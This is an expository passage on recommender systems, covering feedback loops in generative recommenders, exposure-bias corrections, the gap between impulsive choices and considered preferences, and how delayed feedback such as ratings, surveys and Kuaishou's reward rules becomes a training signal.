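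Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon*, applied this kind of simulation to generative models. They compared TIGER and a version of OneRec with two models that use one token per item, SASRec and Mamba4Rec. The OneRec version had no reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests imitation alone. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender offered every user five products, a language model playing the user picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the results. The simulated users started with real Amazon histories, and there were about 4,900 for office products and 19,400 for toys and games.

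By the last cycle on office products, the overlap between two users' lists, on a scale where identical lists score 1, averaged 0.223 for SASRec and 0.138 for Mamba4Rec, but 0.108 for TIGER and 0.064 for OneRec. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing what people see. The results for toys and games complicate this conclusion. The table gives the Gini coefficient of exposure, which is 0 if every item appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few items fill nearly all the places.

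| Model | Items represented by | First cycle | Last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | One token | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | One token | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | Semantic ID | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | Semantic ID | 0.903 | 0.916 |

Exposure became more concentrated for all four models. The increase was smallest for the two generative models, but their exposure was far more concentrated than that of the other two at the start and was still more concentrated at the end.

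TIGER's recommendations also narrowed at the level of semantic IDs. On office products, the ten most common first tokens accounted for 27% of its recommendations in the first cycle and 86.6% in the last. TIGER still varied the items within each group sharing a first token, but it drew on far fewer groups.

Larger models kept more variety. On toys and games, a 3-billion-parameter OneRec still used 129 different first tokens at the end, while a 0.5-billion-parameter one used 63. The effect of scale was weaker on office products. These results are compatible with the finding that scaling LC-Rec didn't eliminate popularity bias, because the two experiments measured different things. A model could use more of its tokens and still be much better at predicting popular items.

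Yang and colleagues didn't calibrate their simulated users against real ones, and they ran each configuration only once. The simulated users had to pick one of the five products even if none suited them, and they couldn't find products on their own. On the Yandex service, about half of all listens are organic, which could slow a feedback loop.

Simulations of other recommenders give conflicting results about how the loop affects individuals. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon data and found that the loop made each person's purchases more diverse, but made purchases across all users less diverse and more concentrated on a few popular items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that individual diversity consistently fell over time when users kept accepting recommendations at a fixed rate. The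 results may differ because the baselines differ. Accepting more recommendations could broaden someone's choices compared with accepting fewer, even if the variety then shrinks with each retraining.

### Weighting plays by the chance of being shown

Inverse propensity weighting is the standard correction for exposure bias. A propensity is the probability that the service shows an item to a user, and the method divides each play by it. In the example, the service showed A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1:

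- A: 270 / 0.9 = 300 weighted plays, or 30% of the 1,000 users
- B: 50 / 0.1 = 500 weighted plays, or 50%

These are the numbers of plays we would expect if everyone had seen each title. A model trained on the weighted plays would give B a probability of 0.625 and A 0.375, reversing their order. The method works because a user with a one-in-ten chance of seeing B counts ten times if they do see it, so on average each user counts once. It assumes that, among users with the same recorded history, those who saw B were no more inclined to like it than those who didn't. If the service picked the users who saw B for a reason missing from the data, their 50% play rate wouldn't apply to the other 900.

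The propensities also have to be accurate. If an engineer estimated B's propensity as 0.2 instead of 0.1, B would get only 250 weighted plays and fall behind A. Many logs don't record propensities at all. A system that always shows its highest-scoring items also gives every other item a propensity of zero, and weighting can't recover information about items that nobody saw.

Very small propensities cause a different problem. Suppose the service shows a third title to one user in a thousand, and that user plays it. The play counts 1,000 times, so the estimated play rate is 100%. If the user ignores the title, the estimate is zero. When the service decides independently for each of N users whether to show a title, with propensity e and true play rate r, the standard error of the estimate is

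√((r/e − r²)/N)

With 1,000 users, this is about 1.6 percentage points for A and 7 for B. It is 71 points for a title that is as appealing as B but has a propensity of 0.001. Engineers often cap the weights to steady the estimates, but this brings back some of the original bias. Netflix's reward-weighted fine-tuning avoids the difficulty by not using propensities.

A service can make the propensities known by choosing some recommendations at random. *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan, 2019) released 160 million Spotify listening sessions, some with uniformly random recommendations. But random recommendations are usually worse, so services have reason to limit them.

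Even with perfect propensities, weighting doesn't remove a trend's effect on the people who saw the item. Suppose a news story about A's lead actor ran while the service was collecting its data, and only 15% of those who saw A would have played it without the story. The weighted estimate is still 30%, because the method corrects only for who saw A, and plays prompted by the story still count. To remove the story's effect, the service would need to know who had read it or have data from a comparable group who hadn't.

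Researchers often combine weighting with imputation, which fills in missing responses with a model's guesses. The result, called a doubly robust estimate, starts from the guess and uses the weighted plays only to correct its errors. If the guess for B is a 40% play rate, the 100 people who saw it should produce 40 plays, but they produced 50. Dividing the ten extra plays by the propensity of 0.1 and spreading them over 1,000 users adds ten percentage points, which gives the correct 50%. With the mistaken propensity of 0.2, the estimate would be 45%, much closer than the 25% from weighting alone.

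Kang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *BPL*, tested a method of this type on three datasets of ratings. It predicted ratings of randomly shown items better than ordinary training did, but did considerably worse on items people had chosen in the usual way. A correction for exposure can therefore look like a failure on the usual hidden-item tests. Kang and colleagues associate accuracy on random items with long-term satisfaction, but they measured only ratings.

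### Separating interest from conformity

Some methods try to split each choice into a lasting preference and a part that depends on circumstances. *Invariant Debiasing Learning for Recommendation via Biased Imputation* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines one of these, InvPref. It assumes that the data come from several environments, such as periods with different trends, and that a person's true preference is whatever stays the same across them.

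InvPref learns two sets of vectors for users and items, one for stable preferences and one for preferences that vary with the environment. A second network predicts the environment from the stable vectors, and training adjusts those vectors until the predictions fail. The environments are not labelled in advance, so the model assigns each interaction to the environment that best predicts it and updates these assignments as training continues.

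The result depends heavily on the assumption about stability. If everyone in the data followed the same trend throughout, the trend would look like a lasting preference. If someone really does love Christmas films, but only in December, the method might treat that as an outside influence. Neither mistake could be detected from the log, because it doesn't label genuine interest.

Bai and colleagues also found that discarding the variable part loses useful information. InvPref's accuracy was unstable over 20 runs with different random starting points, and the part it discarded sometimes predicted people's unbiased responses better than the part it kept. Their method, KD-Debias, combines the two parts and was more accurate on three public datasets.

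### When following others helps

The discarded part can be useful partly because other people's choices contain information about quality. Suppose a comedy and a thriller are equally likely to be the better film, and each person, judging independently, picks the better one 60% of the time. Seven of ten people pick the comedy. Each choice of the comedy multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each choice of the thriller divides them by 1.5. The comedy has four more choices than the thriller, so the odds are 1.5⁴, or about five to one, that it is better, and a newcomer would do well to follow the majority.

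Now suppose five of the seven people who played the comedy were only following friends. That leaves two independent choices for the comedy and three for the thriller, so the thriller is more likely to be the better film. The log is the same in both cases, with seven plays of the comedy and three of the thriller.

Trends can also correct themselves. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how this can happen when enough people resist the majority and choose the better option. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option may eventually become the most popular. A recommender that keeps showing the current favourite could slow this correction, because fewer people would see the alternative.

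Watching what friends watch can also be a benefit. Someone might think a series is mediocre and still be glad to have seen it, because they enjoyed talking about it every week. A method that removed conformity from the data would treat this choice as a distortion, and a low rating would seem to support that. Plain imitation may instead mistakenly recommend the series to people with similar histories whose friends aren't watching it, or to similar viewers a year later, when nobody is talking about it any more.

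## Why users choose things they do not endorse later

Trends, friends and earlier recommendations can lead people to make poor choices, but people also make choices they regret without any outside influence. For example, someone might open an app to watch one video, keep watching for an hour and enjoy very little of it, but the log still records every video they watched.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan illustrate this with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps before noticing. A well-meaning host who concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl may make things worse. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine, but the host can't tell the two cases apart by how fast the bowl empties.

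### An impulsive system and a reflective one

The model treats each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one automatically. If not, system 2, which is reflective and thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities describe a visit:

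- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 still wants more.
- W is the outside option, or what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that the user continues automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

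A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 still wants more and gains v − W per item on average. There is always a first item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − q) items. In the second phase system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds p + p² + p³ and so on, or p/(1 − p) items. Each of them costs the user W and gives system 2 nothing in return. Therefore:

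expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1, the first phase lasts five items and is worth 5 to the user. The table shows what happens when the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

| p | Items per visit | Items after system 2 has had enough | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | +5 |
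| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | +1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9 | −4 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 would lengthen a visit from 6 items to 14 and turn a gain of 4 into a loss of 4. But a user who foresees the loss won't visit at all once p passes 5/6. A company that measured only visit length would see it rise to 10 items as p increased, then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

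The 14-item visits would still happen if users misjudged their own self-control. Someone who believes p is 0.8 when it is 0.9 expects to gain 1 from each visit but loses 4.

### Reading the log of a visit

The log does not show where the first phase ends, because the two phases look the same in it. The number of items in a visit is one plus two random numbers, the first depending on q and the second depending on p in the same way. Swapping the values of p and q therefore leaves the distribution of visit lengths unchanged. If v is 3 and W is 1, a visit is worth 8.5 to the user when q = 0.8 and p = 0.6, but only 1 when q and p are swapped. The log would show an average of 6.5 items per visit in both cases.

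This matters for imitation because each logged item is a training target. In the table's p = 0.8 row, four of every nine targets are items the user would rather have skipped. Moreish content also produces more log entries per visit. If a user visits a feed with p = 0 and a feed with p = 0.8 equally often, the second supplies 9 of every 14 entries, although the user wanted five items per visit from each.

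A service should not necessarily remove everything that appeals to system 1, because the most moreish content is often better in other ways too. Suppose that v = 2 + p, while q and W stay at 0.8 and 1. Net utility then rises from 5 when p is zero to a peak of about 6.5 when p is 0.55, where the average visit is 6.2 items. Visits are longest, at 14.5 items, when p is about 0.905, but the user gains nothing from them. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit until p reaches 0.55, but between 0.55 and 0.905 visits get longer while net utility falls.

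The model's simplifications affect how far we can rely on it. Its items are independent of each other, whereas real feeds adapt during a visit. It also leaves out addiction in the stricter sense, where past use changes how much someone enjoys later use or suffers without it. But Kleinberg and colleagues checked a version in which satisfaction fades gradually with each item, and its users behaved in much the same way.

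### When a biased user looks like an unbiased one

In the two-system model, the user knows that the extra videos weren't worth it. People can also misjudge how good an experience was, and then there may be no regret to find. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Observation to Intervention* whether an AI system could detect such a bias from a user's actions.

The user in this model repeatedly chooses between several options, each with its own unknown chance of a good outcome. The user starts with a belief about each option and updates it correctly after every outcome. To choose, the user randomly draws a plausible success rate for each option from these beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. This rule, called Thompson sampling, leads users to try options they are unsure about and gradually settle on the ones that seem best.

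The bias affects only what the user perceives. With a fixed perceptual bias, a good outcome seems good with probability u and a bad outcome seems good with probability w, whatever the user believed beforehand. The perceived success rate of an option is then

perceived rate = u × true rate + w × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that 20% of the episodes of series A and 60% of the episodes of series B are good. A viewer perceives 90% of the good episodes as good, but also 50% of the bad ones, so A seems good 58% of the time and B 74%. Now suppose that an unbiased viewer lives in another world, where 58% of A's episodes and 74% of B's really are good. Both viewers have the same chance of a good impression each time they pick a given series, and they learn only from these impressions. If they start with the same beliefs, any sequence of choices is as likely for one viewer as for the other.

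The theorem holds for any number of options and rounds. An observer who sees only the choices can't do better than guessing which of the two users made them, however long the log is.

The result depends on the observer not knowing the true success rates, since anyone who knew that A's episodes are good 20% of the time could eventually spot the bias. It also depends on the two users sharing the same starting beliefs and the same rule for choosing. Finally, it assumes that outcomes are either good or bad and that the bias never changes.

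For a recommender, the consequences are milder than the theorem might suggest. If good outcomes are more likely than bad ones to seem good, so that u is greater than w, the perceived rates keep the true order. B is the better series in both worlds, so a model that learned to prefer it would be right. But the observer would be wrong about how good the series are, and so about whether the viewer would have been better off doing something else. The order is reversed only if bad outcomes are more likely to seem good, as they might be with posts that provoke satisfying anger. The same reasoning also covers a bias that is stronger for some items than others, which could easily change the order.

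Ratings given on the spot wouldn't solve the problem, because the biased viewer would honestly report the mistaken impression. A later judgement might solve it if the impression had worn off by then.

Confirmation bias is different because how strongly it distorts an outcome depends on what the user already believes. In the version that Biechy and colleagues analyse, the more confident someone is that an option is good, the more likely they are to overlook a bad outcome. They prove that, with nonzero probability, a user keeps choosing a worse option forever and perceives every outcome as a success. The theorem about identical choices doesn't cover this kind of bias, and whether someone who only watches the user can detect it is still an open question.

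An observer who can intervene can test for confirmation bias by making a user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a sufficiently confident biased user carries on. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures the test needs for a given error rate. The same test can be useless for detecting a fixed bias. On a streaming service, it would also mean deliberately disappointing people, which most companies would be reluctant to do.

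### What it costs to steer a recommender

Perhaps users could correct the recommender themselves by ignoring what tempts them and playing what they would endorse. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worthwhile. In its model, a user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and their impulsive system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers what kind of user it is serving from the recommendations they accept.

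One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Once the singer comes on, the listener stays for a long time. If they always accept both kinds of music, the algorithm gets more listening by playing only the singer. To change this, they have to refuse the singer often enough that calm music produces more listening overall. If they usually listen to six songs when they accept the singer and three when they accept calm music, they have to accept the singer less than half the time. Each time they refuse, they miss songs they would have enjoyed.

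A simplified calculation shows why this takes patience. Suppose a tempting item is worth 2 to the user and a rewarding one 5, and the recommender switches to rewarding items only after three refusals in a row. After five recommendations, a user who accepts every tempting item has gained 10, and so has a user who refuses the first three and then accepts two rewarding ones. The second user is ahead from the sixth recommendation onwards. If the recommender needed ten refusals, that user wouldn't be ahead until the seventeenth.

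Shirali's full analysis also finds a critical horizon. Users must look further ahead than this to train the algorithm to serve them, or they end up serving its objective. Steering the algorithm is harder when many other users really prefer the tempting items, because its initial estimate of a newcomer's preferences is based on theirs. Steering therefore takes a lot of foresight from people whose problem is a lack of self-control.

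A low-effort way to object helps users a great deal. Shirali considers a small button that takes effort to press and gives the user no direct benefit, so pressing it is a credible sign that system 2 is dissatisfied. In the simplified example, suppose one press reduces the user's utility by 0.5 and the recommender accepts the signal immediately. The user can accept the first tempting item, press the button, and be ahead by the second recommendation.

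These are theoretical results for an algorithm that maximises engagement. A model that only imitates might be easier to steer, because it would respond to a changed history by predicting what other people with similar histories chose, though those people might not have chosen any more carefully.

Some evidence suggests that people try to steer their recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), 657 participants listened to music in two sessions. The researchers told some participants that their behaviour would determine personalised recommendations at the end, and told the others that it would help show what the general population likes. People adapted their behaviour to influence what they would get later. A logged skip may therefore come from someone who was enjoying the song but did not want more like it.

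### Evidence from Twitter and from people's phones

These models show that choices can diverge from considered preferences, but not how often they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected tweets from two versions of each person's timeline, one ranked by Twitter's algorithm according to predicted engagement and one showing the newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then asked participants about tweets from both versions, including whether they wanted to see such tweets.

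Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm had picked, but they did not prefer its political tweets. Participants judged that 62% of the political tweets in the algorithm's timeline expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one, and that 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. The algorithm's political tweets also left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what people said they wanted for most content, but a poor one for political tweets, which provoke strong reactions.

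Milli and colleagues also tried reordering the tweets by the participants' stated preferences. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, because people preferred to see fewer tweets from the opposing political side. The audit compared reactions to individual tweets and didn't follow people over time, so it can't show whether a different ranking would have left anyone better off months later.

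Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured self-control more directly in *Digital Addiction*. Around 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use, and the researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They let a random group set daily time limits for themselves, with any change taking effect only the next day. These participants were neither paid nor required to use the limits, and they cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over twelve weeks.

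In the two-system model, people were using system 2 to restrain system 1 in advance. Someone happy with their own choices would have no reason to do this. A second randomly chosen group was paid to use the apps less for about three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. In the three weeks afterwards, they still used the apps 19 minutes less per day, so part of the use was habit.

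Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Unlike the 22-minute figure, this estimate comes from fitting an economic model to the experiment, so it depends on the model's assumptions. The participants all had Android phones and took part during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people's habits were unusual. The study also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. This makes the two-system model's prediction about quitting less reliable, since a user who underestimates p may keep returning even when it leaves them worse off.

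Neither study tested a generative recommender.

### Differences in self-control

The value of p seems to vary between people as well as between items, so learning which items to treat with suspicion may not be enough. *Can't Stop* (2026) tested ways of interrupting endless scrolling on short-video apps with 104 participants over seven days. These included an ordinary pop-up and two interventions that grew gradually stronger, one using visual effects and the other vibration. How well they worked depended partly on the person's impulsivity and self-control. The same video may therefore be a considered choice for one viewer and an automatic one for another, even if their logs are identical.

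*r/ADHD* (2026) analysed posts from a large online community for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Members wrote that they opened their phones in idle moments with hardly any thought, and realised only afterwards how long they had spent. One wrote that leaving took "an unbearable amount of willpower and energy". This difficulty resembles the second phase of a visit, when system 2 favours leaving but the user stays.

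Posts like these can't establish how common the experience is, or that ADHD causes it. People may post mostly when things have gone badly or unusually well, and the analysis had no comparison group. Such lapses also happen to people without ADHD.

*A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise* (2025) tested 135 participants on dark patterns, design tricks that push users towards things they didn't intend. The two groups didn't differ significantly in recognising the tricks, and those with ADHD avoided some of them more often, so people with ADHD are not simply easier to manipulate. In *I've Become More Myself*, 32 adults with ADHD described benefits from short videos about the condition, including a better understanding of themselves. They also worked to stay in control, partly by curating what the algorithm showed them. A recommender that treated all their long sessions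 as regrettable would take away videos they valued.

Datasets that directly record which sessions people regret are still small. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) aimed to predict regretted sessions from the user's context and smartwatch data, with a sample of 21 people, mostly undergraduates. That may be enough to test the method, but it is too few to estimate how common regretted sessions are in a typical log.

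### Instagram's argument for ranking by algorithm

Even if ranking by engagement often serves users poorly, removing ranking might not make them happier. At a briefing for Australian journalists in September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when users switch to a chronological feed, and that their satisfaction scores also drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He also said that "the average user experience gets much worse" (Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*). He explained that companies, brands and publishers fill a chronological feed, and posts from friends get lost among them.

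Mosseri has a stake in this conclusion. Australia was consulting on a law that would let users switch algorithmic ranking off. *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the briefing also launched a promotional series in which celebrities discuss how algorithms help them explore their interests. Two weeks before the briefing, Mosseri had testified for Instagram's owner, Meta, in a trial over child safety. *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that four states accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children and of lying to the public about the risks.

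Constantin objects that Mosseri is really complaining about lost engagement, and engagement is what Australian legislators want to reduce. That is a fair reply to the 50% figure, but it doesn't answer the claim about satisfaction, which would matter if accurate. The claim is plausible, since researchers outside Twitter found that its users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. A feed sorted by time favours whoever posts most, and how often someone posts is not a measure of what people want.

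*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantial welfare gains over a standard list of bestsellers, though some shoppers gained much more than others. The gains were in consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay. Economists usually estimate this from people's choices, so the result depends on the assumption that shoppers chose what was good for them, and can't be used to test whether they did.

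But a chronological feed is only one alternative to ranking by engagement. If satisfaction falls when a service stops ranking, then some ranking is better than none, but satisfaction could still rise if the service ranked by something closer to users' considered judgement. Mosseri's comparison doesn't test that possibility, though Milli and colleagues began to test it by reordering feeds by users' stated preferences.

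### Is it paternalistic to override a choice?

If a streaming service predicted which shows people would regret watching and recommended them less, some would object that this is paternalistic, because the company would be deciding that adults should have wanted something other than what they chose. It isn't obvious that a person's judgment the next morning, when they are tired, is better than their judgment the night before, when they were enjoying the series.

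The two-system model can't settle whether system 1's enjoyment should count, because Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences and give that enjoyment no weight. This assumption can change whether a visit counts as worthwhile. In the 14-item visit, nine items came after system 2 had had enough, and the net value was −4. If each of those nine gave momentary pleasure worth 0.5, counting it would raise the visit's value to +0.5.

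Stated preferences are also biased. People may tell a survey that they want documentaries because they would like to be the kind of person who watches them. Regret can also reflect guilt more than the quality of the experience. In *r/ADHD*, members connected lost time with self-blame and doubts about their character, and some found these feelings more distressing and longer-lasting than the original problem. Someone in that state might regret an evening of television that did them no harm.

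The wording of a survey question also matters. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports several platforms' experience with surveys about individual items. Some models that predicted survey answers also predicted long-term user retention, depending on the question's wording and how the platform defined retention. Even when predicted answers do predict retention, the survey may not measure benefit, since people also return out of habit.

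A later survey answer is not necessarily more accurate than a click, since guilt and aspiration distort surveys while impulse inflates clicks. Because these errors have different causes, we can be more confident that a recommendation served the user when the click and the survey answer agree, as they did for most tweets in the Twitter audit. If they disagree, we should find out why before trusting either.

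The charge of paternalism also wrongly assumes that following clicks is neutral. A recommender has to put something first, and a service that ranks by engagement has decided, on the user's behalf, to favour whatever people find hardest to resist. *Australia's proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a speech in which Australia's communications minister, Annika Wells, made a similar point about platforms, which choose what to amplify. She said they have optimised for engagement and attachment at the expense of wellbeing.

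The objection is weakest when users ask for restraint. The people who set limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were acting on their own judgement, not someone else's. Members of the ADHD community proposed much stricter measures, such as timed lock boxes for their phones and alarms that stop only when they scan a barcode in another room. *r/ADHD* recommends letting users control how strong such barriers are and when they can be overridden. *Compass* (2026) applies a similar idea to the feed itself, adjusting it to reflections people give while using it.

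Lawmakers have mostly chosen this kind of approach. Under the Australian proposal, feeds would have no algorithmic recommendations by default, but Wells said that anyone happy with their algorithm could keep it. In the United States, Meta began letting teenagers, but not adults, opt out of Instagram's algorithm in December 2026. Bell (2026) reports in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* that this was part of a multibillion-dollar settlement with state attorneys general. A default still influences people, since many never change their settings, but it leaves the final decision with them.

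The objection is much stronger when a company infers from behaviour alone that someone didn't mean what they chose. Biechy and colleagues' theorem is a reason for caution here. If a biased user and an unbiased one can produce the same log, a service that corrects for bias using only the log will sometimes overrule people who knew what they wanted.

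## How regret and other later feedback become training signals

A service can use what people do after a choice as evidence of whether they regret it. They may stop watching, give a thumbs-down, return a product or answer a survey. Most of this evidence is ambiguous, and the clearest often comes late or not at all.

### What arrives after a choice

| Signal | When it arrives | Who gives it | What else could explain it | How it can mislead |
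|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Within seconds, or weeks into a series | Everyone who stops | Lack of time, an interruption | A favourite looks like a failure |
| Completion | At the end of the item | Everyone who finishes | Autoplay, habit, wanting to know the ending | A dull series looks like a success |
| Thumbs or rating | Minutes to months later | A minority, often with strong opinions | Mood, or an attempt to steer the recommender | Silence looks like approval |
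| Written review | Days or weeks later | Usually a smaller minority | Late delivery, a rude seller, a paid reviewer | The product gets the blame for the delivery |
| Return or refund | Days or weeks later | Buyers who find it worth the trouble | Wrong size, a cheaper offer elsewhere | Cheap disappointments look like successes |
| "Not interested" | When the item appears, or soon after | People who notice the button | Having seen the item already | A passing mood hides a lasting interest |
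| Survey answer | Usually during or just after viewing | People the service asks and who reply | Haste, guilt, aspiration | The answer comes before the regret |

Nearly every viewer provides abandonment and completion data, but these signals are the hardest to interpret. What a viewer does next can help distinguish disappointment from running out of time for a favourite show, the case Chidambaram and colleagues mentioned. Someone who stopped because it was bedtime will often resume the next day, whereas someone who watches three other series that week and never goes back was probably disappointed. However, the service has to wait a week for this evidence.

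Deliberate feedback is clearer but scarcer, and people rarely give it for mediocre items. A viewer may not rate a dull film, and a shopper may put a disappointing phone case in a drawer because returning it takes more effort than it is worth. If training treats a lack of feedback as approval, both count as good choices.

### Turning behaviour into one number

Before a model can learn from later feedback, engineers have to link the feedback to the recommendation it concerns. A common method is to give every recommendation an identifier and store it with the user, the item and the time. When a thumbs-down arrives, a program looks for the matching recommendation within a set period, perhaps 30 days. Some matches are arbitrary, because a user may have seen a series on the homepage three times before playing it, and the thumbs-down may be about the fourth episode, which the homepage never showed.

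The service then combines the signals into a reward. Kuaishou's push notifications, the messages its app sends to people's phones, show how this works in a generative recommender. A model that learns only from clicks on notifications will tend to favour clickbait, because a misleading title gets the click before anyone sees the video. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HGenPush*, therefore score the videos a user watches after clicking, by fixed rules:

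| Behaviour | Points |
|---|---|
| A proper play, a visit to the author's profile, or time spent in the comments | +2 |
| A like, follow, share or comment | +1 |
| A very short play | −2 |
| A dislike | −5 |
| A report | −10 |

The points add up, so a video that someone plays properly and likes gets 3, and one that they play properly and dislike gets −3. The system then compares each video with the others from the same session, up to 50 of them:

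advantage = (reward − session average) / session standard deviation

Suppose the rewards in a session are 3, 2 and −2. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2.16, so the advantages are 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. Training makes the model more likely to recommend the first two videos and less likely to recommend the third, while it continues to learn from clicks.

The rules don't account for why someone behaved as they did. A favourite video gets −2 if the viewer stops watching because their bus has arrived, and an infuriating one gets +2 if the viewer stays to argue in the comments. Comparing videos within a session can also make bad videos more likely to be recommended. If all three videos were bad, with rewards of −2, −2 and −5, the advantages would be 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, so training would make the two videos that the user quickly abandoned more likely.

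Adding this stage barely changed the model's ability to predict clicks. Its hit rate at 100 went from 0.396 to 0.394, whereas weighting clicks by watch time cut it to 0.339. In a live test, the stage raised complete plays by 0.90%, likes by 0.75% and shares by 7.57%. Liang and colleagues take these gains as evidence of higher satisfaction. The gains do suggest that fewer people clicked and left at once, but the reward includes likes and shares, so they aren't an independent check on it. A fall in dislikes and reports would be more direct evidence of less clickbait, but the published results for this stage don't include either measure.

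### A thumbs-down on day five

Kuaishou's rules work quickly because most of the behaviour they score happens within minutes. A user may take days to decide whether a choice was a good one, and by then a model that trains every night will have already learned from that choice.

In this invented example, a model recommends either a thriller or a drama to one member, with a starting probability of 0.5 for each. When the member plays a thriller, training raises the thriller score by 1 − p and lowers the drama score by the same amount, where p is the model's current probability for thrillers. This is an ordinary training step on the next-item loss, with a step size of 1. When a thumbs-down arrives, the service reverses the sign of the step.

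| Day | What happens | Probability of a thriller afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The member plays a thriller, which counts as positive | 0.73 |
| 3 | The model recommends another thriller and the member plays it | 0.82 |
| 5 | The member gives the first thriller a thumbs-down | 0.77 |

After the thumbs-down, the model is still much more likely to recommend a thriller than it was at the start. The correction is smaller than the original step because p is now higher, which makes 1 − p smaller. If the service had waited until day five and trained once, with the thumbs-down included, the probability would have fallen to 0.27.

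Engineers could instead delete the first play and retrain the model from scratch. That gives 0.73, because the second play is still in the log. But the second play may have happened only because the model had counted the first as a success and recommended something similar.

In a real service, the training step on day one also affects other members, because the model uses the same parameters for everyone. It makes the model slightly more likely to recommend thrillers to members with similar histories. Some of them will play one, and the log will record those plays without a thumbs-down.

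### Waiting, and allowing for what hasn't arrived

A service could avoid this problem by keeping each play out of the training data until the later feedback arrives. But it would then learn nothing about a new series during the first days after release, when recommendations may matter most, and it would still have to decide how long to wait.

Another option is to train at once but allow for feedback that is still to come. Suppose 10% of plays eventually get a thumbs-down, and 40% of those arrive within a day. A play that has had none after one day could still get one. If P is the share of plays that eventually get a thumbs-down and F is the fraction of thumbs-downs that have arrived so far, the probability is

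P(1 − F) / (1 − PF) = 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.96 ≈ 6%

The service could therefore count the play as 94% positive on day one. If 90% of thumbs-downs arrive within a week, a play with none by day seven has about a 1% chance of getting one later, so the service could raise the label to 99%.

This works only if the delays are similar across items. A viewer may need three weeks to learn that a long mystery series has a bad ending, but only an hour to learn the same about a film. If the service applies one average delay to both, it will overrate the series for most of those three weeks.

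Allowing for delay also doesn't account for feedback that users never give. The 10% includes only people who eventually press the button. If another 20% are just as disappointed but never press it, the model will count them as satisfied, however long the wait.

### Asking people directly

Some companies try to fill this gap with surveys. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), from Kuaishou and Renmin University of China, argue that questionnaires reveal users' true preferences better than likes do. A questionnaire records dissatisfaction as well as satisfaction, and other users' answers don't influence it, which would avoid the conformity seen in Music Lab.

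But few people answer satisfaction questionnaires. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kuaishou system that shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Users click on fewer than 2% of these questionnaires. A million views would therefore produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers.

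In ordinary training, so few questionnaire answers would have almost no influence beside the many clicks and watch times. Kuaishou's system therefore uses the answers to train a separate set of parameters, which behavioural data can't overwrite. The main model can use the output of these parameters, and an extra training objective nudges its ranking towards the order the answers imply.

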